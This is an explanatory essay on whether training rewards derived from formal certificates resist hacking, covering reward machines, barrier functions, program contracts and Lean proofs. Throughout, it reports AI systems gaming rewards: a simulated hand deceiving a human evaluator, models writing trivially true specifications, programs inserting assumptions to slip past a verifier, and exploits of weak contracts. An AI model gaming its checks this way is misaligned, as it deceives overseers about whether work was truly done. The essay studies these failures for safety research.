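# Are rewards derived from formal certificates harder to hack?

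## What a certificate is and how it becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. After it acts, it receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Designers like this method because they only have to specify how to score the behaviour they want, not the behaviour itself. But a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

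Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when the reward used in training goes up while the designers get less of what they wanted. That reward is a proxy for a true objective, which usually nobody has written down. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward for the attic alone scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A reward for the attic and the bedroom produces no such reversal, even though it still ignores the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but Skalse and colleagues also prove that hardly any proxy is unhackable once policies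 may randomise freely.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes two refinements to the definition of reward hacking. First, the proxy must be a reasonable stand-in for the true reward. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking. Second, the outcome must fall below a threshold that marks it as bad, because a policy that ends up somewhat short of the best possible result has not hacked its reward. The second refinement matters for certificates in particular because it distinguishes a system that merely proves fewer theorems than its designers hoped from one that collects the reward for proofs without proving what they wanted.

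### Three sources of reward

Designers can write a reward by hand, as they did for the Lego block, but these rewards tend to fail because they leave out a requirement. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller reward for stacking would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

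Designers can instead learn the reward. They collect human judgements about which of two outputs is better and train a neural network, the learned reward model, to predict them. They no longer have to write the reward by hand, but the network learns the judges' mistakes too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Even if the judges made no mistakes, the reward model could be unreliable on some outputs, because its training data covers only some of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards the outputs that the training data covers least, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

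The third way is to compute the reward from a formal certificate. This is a kind of verifiable reward, meaning that a program checks the output instead of a person or learned judge. Training on verifiable rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most verifiable rewards don't involve a certificate. Instead, a program compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code on a set of tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test suites, which cover a fraction of the possible inputs, from program verifiers, which determine whether a program is right on every input, relative to a formal statement of what "right" means. A program can pass a test suite and still be wrong on the inputs it doesn't cover.

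### Finding an answer and checking one

Certificates were in use before they were applied to training. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, explain the idea with the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program returns 6 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, along with the integers −1 and 1 as a certificate. A second, much simpler program confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = (−1)·12 + 1·18. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides the right-hand side of that equation, and hence divides 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The user can therefore accept the answer without reading or trusting the first program.

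The example has three parts that recur in every case below. The specification is the precise statement that the output must satisfy, here that 6 is the greatest common divisor. The certificate is the pair (−1, 1), an object that meets checkable conditions, and those conditions imply the specification. The checker is the program that tests the conditions. For this to work, someone must prove once that the conditions imply the specification, and the checker must actually test them. A checker can be much shorter than the algorithm whose output it checks. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, one algorithm and its description fill fifteen pages, and its checker fits on one.

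Certificates appeal to people who train neural networks because nobody can inspect a large network and establish that its outputs are correct. A certificate makes that inspection unnecessary, provided that the small program that checks the certificate is sound and the specification is the right one.

### Invariants and barrier functions

A loop invariant is a property that holds before a loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves, so it still holds when the loop stops. *Loop invariants* (2012) traces these conditions to Floyd and Hoare, two founders of program verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, keeping a counter i and a running sum s. The specification requires the final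 sum to equal n(n+1)/2.

The invariant is that s = i(i+1)/2 and i is at most n. At the start both i and s are zero, so it holds. Each pass raises i by one and adds the new value to s, and since i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, the equation holds again. The loop stops when i reaches n, at which point the invariant has turned into the specification. The verifier does not run the program to establish this, and the argument is no longer for n = 5,000,000 than for n = 5. (That the loop stops at all needs a separate argument: n − i drops by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.)

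Barrier functions carry the same reasoning over to machines that move. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state of the machine, and the safe set is the set of states where h is at least 0. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, who trained a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs, use for each obstacle the width of the gap between it and the robot. The condition on every step is

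h(next) ≥ ρ · h(now), with ρ between 0 and 1.

If ρ = 0.9 and a robot starts with 1.0 m of clearance, each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining gap. At least 0.9 m therefore remains after the first step, 0.81 m after the second, about 0.35 m after ten and about 5 mm after fifty. After k steps, at least ρᵏ times the starting clearance remains, a bound that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Setting ρ = 1 would forbid the robot to come any closer, while ρ = 0 would let it close the whole gap in a single step, as long as it did not go through the obstacle. Every safe state must also have an available action that meets the condition, since otherwise the robot could reach a spot from which every move violates it.

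A barrier function lets us prove a statement about all possible paths by checking individual states. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose barrier functions and Lyapunov functions, which certify stability in a similar way. In one of their problems, a point moves in a plane. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed a steering rule and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it.

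Four inequalities then had to hold. The steering must stay within its limits, the function must be at least 0 wherever the point can start, it must be negative throughout the forbidden disc, and the motion must always point inwards on the unit circle. Automatic solvers confirmed the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only applicable solver reached its thirty-second limit. The third attempt to prove it in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof, succeeded. Cao and colleagues obtained fully checked certificates for 81 of the 105 problems in their benchmark.

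### Temporal logic and reward machines

Some tasks depend on the order of events, and no single state shows whether the system has completed them. Temporal logic is a formal language for such tasks. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) lists its main operators: "always" (the property holds at every step), "eventually" (it holds at some step), and "until" (one property holds up to when another becomes true, which must happen). For an agent that has to collect two keys in either order, the formula is "eventually key A, and eventually key B".

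A reward machine turns such a formula into a reward. It is a finite-state machine that reads events and gives rewards according to its current state, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The machine starts in a first state, where it gives no reward, and moves to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward. The robot also gets no reward for reaching the office without coffee, because the machine is still in its first state.

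This is a certificate in a slightly loose sense. The formula is a specification, the machine is its checker, and the only evidence is the recorded run. A run that ends in the rewarded state shows that the robot delivered the coffee in that episode, but not that it will in the next one, whereas the invariant in Tan's program covers every n.

### Contracts and theorems

A program contract consists of preconditions, which must hold when the program starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. Ma and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a list for a value x and returns a position i. It has no preconditions, though a faster search method might require the list to be sorted. It has three postconditions: i is from 0 to the length of the list; if i is less than the length, the entry at position i is x; and no entry before position i is x. If i equals the length, x is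 not in the list.

The verifier takes the program, the contract and some annotations, such as loop invariants, and derives proof obligations, which are logical conditions that together imply that the program meets its contract. It then passes these to an automatic solver. The annotations are the certificate here, and they are usually the hard part. Ma and colleagues report that most base models are much weaker at writing them than at writing the code.

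A proof assistant such as Lean has the same three parts in their purest form. The theorem statement is the specification, the proof is the certificate, and a small program called the kernel is the checker. Tan's smallest example is the theorem that if a = b then b = a, and its one-line proof uses the symmetry of equality. The kernel accepts the line because it proves exactly that statement.

### From a verdict to a number

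Training needs a numerical reward, but a checker only accepts or rejects. The simplest conversion gives a fixed reward for acceptance and zero for rejection. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) does this for temporal logic, assigning each formula a reward that the agent receives when its history satisfies the formula. The weakness of this scheme is that an untrained model fails nearly every time. If every attempt scores zero, a proof that is one step short scores the same as a program that does not compile, and the rewards provide no training signal.

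Ma and colleagues therefore reward partial proofs. They count a task's obligations of each kind in advance, then score a program by the weighted average of the shares it discharges. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and the two kinds have weights of 1 and 0.5. A program that meets everything except one postcondition scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, so it scores well above any partial one.

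*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) favours temporal logic languages that score on a continuous scale how nearly a run satisfies a formula. Yang and colleagues turn the barrier condition into a penalty with two parts. The first is the amount by which the robot's proposed action falls short of the condition, which is zero when the action meets it. The second grows, up to a limit of 1, with the distance between the proposed action and the one a safety filter would substitute.

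A certificate can enter training through the reward or in other ways. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, also find certificates in constraints on the policy, in the loss that training minimises, and in checks on the finished system.

### The chain from intention to behaviour

There are now several steps between what the designers want and what the system does, and each can be sound or unsound independently of the others. The table shows these steps for the list search and the robot.

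| Link | Searching a list | Robot near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Find the value if it is there | Do not hit anything |
| Specification | Three postconditions | The gap h stays at or above 0 |
| Checker | The verifier and its solver | Code that computes h and tests the inequality |
| Numerical reward | Share of obligations proved, plus a bonus | Penalty for falling short |
| Behaviour in the world | The program at work in other software | The robot walking through a real room |

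A hack can occur at any of these links. A system that deals with people can alter the intention itself. For example, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is rewarded for satisfying its users and nudges them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

The specification is the link that worries most critics, and the list search shows why. If we delete the third postcondition, the one about earlier entries, a one-line program can meet the contract by returning the length of the list without looking at it, because the length lies in the allowed range and the second postcondition applies only to smaller results. The proof is still valid, but it is worthless because it doesn't show that the program searches the list. Something similar happened in *Re:Form* (2025), where a language model had to write specifications for existing programs and earned a reward when the Dafny verifier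 accepted them. The model produced specifications so weak that they were trivially true.

A program can get past the checker by including an instruction to assume what it should prove, because the solver accepts the assumption without proof. Ma and colleagues search every submission for such instructions and give the lowest scores to those that contain them. Checkers can also contain honest mistakes. When Alkassar and colleagues formally verified the one-page LEDA checker, which tests whether a set of edges in a graph is a valid matching, they found that it never checked whether those edges were in the graph.

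A numerical reward that gives credit for partial progress introduces its own gap between what is rewarded and what is intended. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones. Partial credit for proofs can be exploited in the same way. The trivial invariant "true" holds at the start and after every pass through a loop, so it would earn credit if the scorer counted whatever the program had managed to prove. Ma and colleagues fix the list of proof obligations beforehand for this reason. The translation into a reward can also be inexact for mathematical reasons. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which deals with formulas about continuous signals, gives only a lower-bound guarantee, because it is unknown whether every such formula translates into the kind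 of automaton that exact equivalence would need.

Finally, a certificate about a model of a robot applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a fault in the simulator's physics. Reward machines similarly depend on detectors that report events such as "coffee picked up". Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that these detectors work perfectly, but concede that this is unrealistic in many real problems.

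### Three meanings of "harder to hack"

People who argue about whether certificates are "harder to hack" often mean different things by the phrase. One meaning is that the reward accepts fewer wrong outputs. Certificates do better than tests by this standard. A program that memorises the answers to twenty test cases passes all twenty, but a verifier with the full contract for the list search rejects it.

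"Harder to hack" can also mean that a system must search more to find a wrong output that gets rewarded. This does not follow from the first meaning. A specification may have only one hole, but if a one-line program can exploit it and the correct solution takes ten lines and two invariants, training may well find the hole first. The difficulty also depends on the system doing the searching. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, so a reward that held up for last year's system can fail for its successor. A reward can also fail late in a single training run. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

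"Harder to hack" can also mean that people can detect and repair a hack more easily. A formal specification helps here because people can read it, an advantage that has little to do with proof. A reader can notice that the list search lacks its third postcondition, and adding that line permanently rules out the one-line program. With a learned reward model, people can give more feedback on the bad outputs and retrain, but they have no single line to fix and no assurance that a close variant of the hack will not still score well. The size of the advantage depends on the length of the specification. In the two collections that Ma and colleagues trained on, the median specification is 16 lines for textbook-style Dafny programs and 117 lines for changes to real Python projects, where it often spans several interacting functions. Missing clauses are much harder to spot in the Python specifications.

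## The case that certificates make rewards harder to hack

People who train theorem provers, which are language models that write formal proofs, make this case most plainly. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) write in *FormalRewardBench* that policies can hack learned reward models, whereas rewards from a proof assistant are "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate". Tan calls Lean, Dafny and similar verifiers "an ideal reward signal for correctness".

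Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want certificates for whole systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving a system a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier produces the guarantee from a safety specification and a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes of this kind, including one that would distil part of what a network has learned into formally verified code. The definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't require anyone to train on the guarantee, but its advocates, like the prover researchers, rely on a mechanical check against a written statement.

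Researchers who derive rewards from temporal logic mainly worry about human error. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) call designing rewards by hand "tedious and error-prone". They would rather designers write the task as a formula and let software turn it into a reward.

### Every input instead of a sample

Tests check only a sample of inputs. They give weaker protection in training than in ordinary software development, because training keeps producing programs and reinforces whichever ones pass. A program that fails on one input in a thousand will pass twenty randomly chosen tests 98% of the time and a thousand tests 37% of the time, so training will often reward it as much as a correct program.

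*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) defines a safe program as one that never commits a violation on any input. An invariant can prove that a program is safe, but some safe programs have no proof of safety in the formal theory that the checker uses.

When a reward depends on a proof, a sound checker sometimes rejects a correct program, but it never accepts one that breaks the specification. These wrongful rejections slow learning and push the policy towards programs that are easy to prove, but the policy can't exploit them to get credit for wrong programs.

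*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similar argument about computer security. A proof that an AI agent can only operate within approved systems eliminates a whole class of vulnerabilities, whereas a patch fixes one instance. Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few engineers wrote them, but the agenda predicts that AI coding agents will greatly reduce that labour.

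### No learned weights to exploit

A learned reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, and training pushes the policy towards those scored too high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can raise its score under such a model by apologising more.

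Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this goes wrong. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score R:

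- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, which measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, and by d = 5 the gain is gone. A better reward model with half the β would double both the highest score and the d at which it occurs, but the score would still fall after that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

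Simple noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise that is bounded or normally distributed, selecting on the proxy raises the gold score by less than the proxy score, but Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score still rises. A decline requires another kind of noise, or errors that are related to what the policy does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the second possibility by splitting a judge's score into the true reward, a bias towards features such as length or flattery, and noise. It describes reward hacking as training pressure that accumulates on the bias. Some errors do not cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks all outputs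 correctly, so selecting on it cannot lower the true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimisation also in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to it. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that retraining the reward model on new human feedback as the policy changes only slows over-optimisation, and that each round gains less than the one before.

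More comparison data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, though in several settings a plain logarithm did about as well. If the square-root law held exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A proof checker does not learn from comparisons, so this limit does not apply to it.

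Written criteria are not enough to prevent reward hacking if a language model decides whether an answer meets them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria. A cheap language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the weighted share it met was the reward. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to about 16 points. The stronger judge is also a language model and can be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite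 directions.

When the task is to prove a fixed theorem and the checker is sound, every accepted proof is valid, however long the policy has trained and however strange its output looks. The bias term is therefore zero for every output that earns the reward. Defenders of certificates are in effect claiming that β is zero in the best-of-n formula, at least as long as the theorem is the one the designers wanted.

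Ulusan and colleagues tested how well language models could tell correct Lean proofs from incorrect ones. They paired 250 correct proofs with incorrect versions, some of which included comments defending the flawed reasoning. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation for 59.8% of the pairs. Lean accepts all of the correct proofs and none of the incorrect ones. That model is now about a year old and its successors may do much better, but even a judge that is right 99% of the time makes errors that a model could learn to exploit during training.

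### One meaning, and a text to repair

Attaching a number to an event is a poor way to state a requirement, as an example from Hahn and colleagues shows. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling electrical wire blocks the way between two of them. The robot can take the long way back or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot one time in five. Its designers give it a reward for each completed round, with later rewards counting for less, and the robot learns to try fixing the wire despite the risk.

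A rough count shows why. If every leg of the patrol takes the same time, a round takes four legs once the wire is fixed and six if the robot keeps avoiding it. In twelve legs the cautious robot completes two rounds. The other completes three if it survives, which is 2.4 on average. Nobody made an arithmetical mistake here. The designers wanted the robot to keep patrolling for ever, and they had written something else. Temporal logic lets them write exactly that requirement, and it has one meaning. Under the method that Hahn and colleagues propose, the robot first maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and the reward per round only decides between policies that do equally well on it. (Whether a translation into rewards preserves the formula's meaning is a separate problem.)

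Hahn and colleagues concede that no one can rule out specification gaming in advance, but they claim that when it happens, the behaviour gives clues to the missing constraint. In the boat race, the designers assumed that the boat would try to finish, but the reward didn't require it. If they add the missing clause, "eventually finish the race", they can keep rewarding the boat for hitting targets.

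Tan went through the same cycle with programs. Initial training in Dafny raised the average verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but an analysis showed that the models were exploiting weak specifications. Tan sorted the exploits into patterns, removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its programs after feedback from the verifier. The pass rate on the cleaned-up tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller but much better evidence of skill, and Tan could get it only because the specifications were readable.

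### Provers and machine-checked mathematics

Theorem provers are the best evidence that training on a checker works. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover both learned from Lean's checks of their own proof attempts, as Tan recounts, and AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Seed-Prover 1.5 later used the approach to solve nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of competition and graduate-level problems. These scores are hard to explain as reward hacking, because the theorem statement is fixed before the prover starts and the only way to score is to prove it.

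Prover researchers mainly complain that a pass-or-fail reward is too sparse. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used the same checker to give a more detailed reward. Lean proofs consist of commands called tactics, and Lean reports where the first error occurs. In a failed proof, Kim and Yun gave the tactics before that point a different score from the failing tactic and everything after it, without using a learned judge. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one prover's success rate on olympiad-level problems from 56.7% to 59.2%. On a set of undergraduate problems, the success rate barely changed (19.1% before, 19.0% after).

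In 2026 machine checking reached some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In August, Claude agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and the only Lean people wrote was the theorem's one-line statement. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean.

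On 20 November Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, but certifying it didn't require that. The work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added the hypothesis, that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, to Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

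These results show that a small checker can determine whether a very large AI-written output is right, but not that anyone used the checker as a training reward. When Claude found another result about the zeta function in August, Anthropic produced the Lean version after the discovery. The famous theorems are therefore evidence that the check is exact, while the evidence that a policy can train against such a check without learning to cheat comes from the provers, which worked on much easier problems.

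### What the case takes for granted

Every success above started from a short statement that experts already agreed on. The Lean community blog lists the correctness of the statement as a separate criterion from the validity of the proof, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. According to Tan, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the key theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a frontier result in mathematics. Contracts for ordinary programs rarely get that much attention.

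The checker also has to be sound. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists this first among four conditions that a proof of safety depends on and cannot itself establish. The people who verified the Riemann proof guarded against an unsound checker by running several, written in different programming languages, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. A training run that only checks whether a file compiles has none of these protections.

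Guaranteed safe AI requires more assumptions because its specifications describe the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) tries to make this requirement manageable for AI agents that use software tools. The agent must supply a proof that an operation respects a contract before the operation runs, and nobody has to model the agent's reasoning. But the guarantee holds only if the formal description covers every relevant change during execution, including changes from outside.

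Some tasks have no specification. Yang, Guo and colleagues used a language model as judge because medical advice has no ground truth. A proof assistant could not replace that judge until someone formally specified what good medical advice is.

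## The case that the hack moves to the specification

Sceptics start from the fact that somebody has to write the specification. A certificate proves that behaviour meets the specification, but reward hacking occurs in the gap between the specification and what its designers wanted, and no such proof can close that gap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often a case of an agent optimising the objective exactly as specified, which is what a certificate guarantees. In the list search with the missing postcondition, the proof was valid, but the hack had moved from the program to the contract.

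This argument needs no mathematics, but Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to make it airtight.

### When a proxy is unhackable

The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

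J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, though it may give them the same value when one is truly better. Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it can't reverse any ranking, and an equivalent proxy puts all policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxy is unhackable.

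If a policy set contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. An open set is a region in which one can change any action probability slightly and remain inside. The theorem therefore applies to the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose their actions at random. Restricting the set to good policies doesn't help, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best value also include an open set. The same is true of the policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

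The proof relies on value being linear in a policy's visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. The policy's value is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of visit counts in which value rises fastest. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true reward coincide (ignoring any direction in which no policy can move), some small step raises the proxy value and lowers the true one, and an open set of policies has room for that step.

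Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had overlooked, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, and a non-trivial proxy either agrees with a non-trivial true reward or reverses it. The exception is of limited help, because the designers may have written a different proxy from the unhackable one.

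### Three programs and two contracts

Suppose a language model has to write the list search described earlier. It earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its program and 0 otherwise. It can write any of three programs. The designers value a correct program highly even without a proof.

| Program | True worth | Reward under the full contract | Reward without the third postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
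| A: searches correctly, with a proof | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B: searches correctly, no proof | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C: returns the list's length without looking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the full contract, the reward is unhackable if the model always writes the same program. Program A beats the others on both measures, and B and C tie on reward, which does not count as a reversal.

But language models sample their outputs. A model that writes A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.3 and a true worth of 3. A model that always writes B has a reward of 0 and a true worth of 8. The worse model gets the higher reward, so the reward is hackable even though the contract is complete and the verifier makes no mistakes. The same thing happens close to the optimum. If a model writes A 97% of the time, B 2% and C 1%, moving 0.3 percentage points from B to A and 0.7 from B to C raises the reward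 from 0.97 to 0.973 but lowers the true worth from 9.86 to 9.81.

This reversal is harmless. A model that earns the maximum reward always writes A, the program the designers like best. C earns no reward, so training does not reinforce it.

Without the third postcondition, C gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0, so the reward is hackable even for a model that always writes the same program. Maximising the reward doesn't fix this, because a model with a perfect score could write A, C or any mix of the two, and its true worth could be anything from 10 (always A) to 0 (always C). The model may well learn to write C first, because C is much shorter.

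According to the theorem, both contracts give hackable rewards, but the sceptics' informal argument applies only to the contract with the missing clause. The theorem is therefore less useful to them than it looks, because it does not distinguish harmless reversals from ruinous ones.

### Any scalar reward

The theorem covers every reward function that assigns a number to a state and an action, whether an engineer wrote it, a neural network learned it, or Lean's kernel computes it.

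One might object that a reward machine pays according to what happened earlier, whereas the theorem requires a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to remove this difficulty by including the machine's state in the environment's state. "In the corridor" becomes two states, "in the corridor with coffee" and "in the corridor without coffee", and every policy earns the same return as before. The same method works for programs if the state is the text written so far and there is a limit on its length. The true reward must also be a function of the enlarged state. (Robots that move through continuous space are strictly outside the theorem, which Skalse and colleagues prove only for finite environments.)

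The theorem applies equally to certificates, hand-written rewards and learned reward models, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three. It refutes the claim that a certificate makes a reward unhackable, but not the claim that certificates make rewards *harder* to hack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defends its programme on similar grounds, pointing out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should optimise.

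Sceptics can reply that formal specifications tend to be narrow, and that narrowness is dangerous. Skalse and colleagues consider a reward for a narrow task as a proxy for people's broader values, and conclude that the two will always be hackable. Their result does not show how much damage a narrow objective can do.

### What the specification leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all grow indefinitely. The person gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and always rises when one of those rises.

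Suppose the robot settles in a final state where an attribute omitted from its objective is still above its minimum. The robot could reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it hadn't finished optimising. If the process settles at all, every omitted attribute must end up at its minimum.

The damage depends on how low that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each attribute yields diminishing returns or becomes harder and harder to increase.

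Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes can't go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 for each of the first two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried all six pairs of attributes as the objective, and every pair eventually made the designers worse off than at the start.

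This explains why the household robot could safely ignore the kitchen when it was rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the attic doesn't make the kitchen dirtier. Leaving an attribute out of the specification becomes harmful when the system can sacrifice that attribute to get more reward.

A barrier function usually depends on only a few of the things people care about. Imagine a robot carrying a tray of coffee across a room. Its barrier function h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot also earns a reward for speed. Neither depends on the tilt of the tray. Keeping the tray level takes effort that could go into moving faster, so a fully optimised policy won't do it unless doing so happens to help. The robot spills the coffee, even though it never hits an obstacle and the proof that it won't is correct.

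Using a barrier penalty partly answers this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires an objective that can always go higher, but a barrier penalty is zero once the robot meets the condition, so extra clearance earns nothing. If designers used h itself as the reward, the robot would give up everything else for another metre of clearance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires that a specification be possible to satisfy completely, because that relieves the pressure to optimise further. But a barrier that the robot can fully satisfy removes only the pressure that comes from the barrier. The reward for speed still pushes the robot to tilt the tray, and the barrier doesn't penalise tilting.

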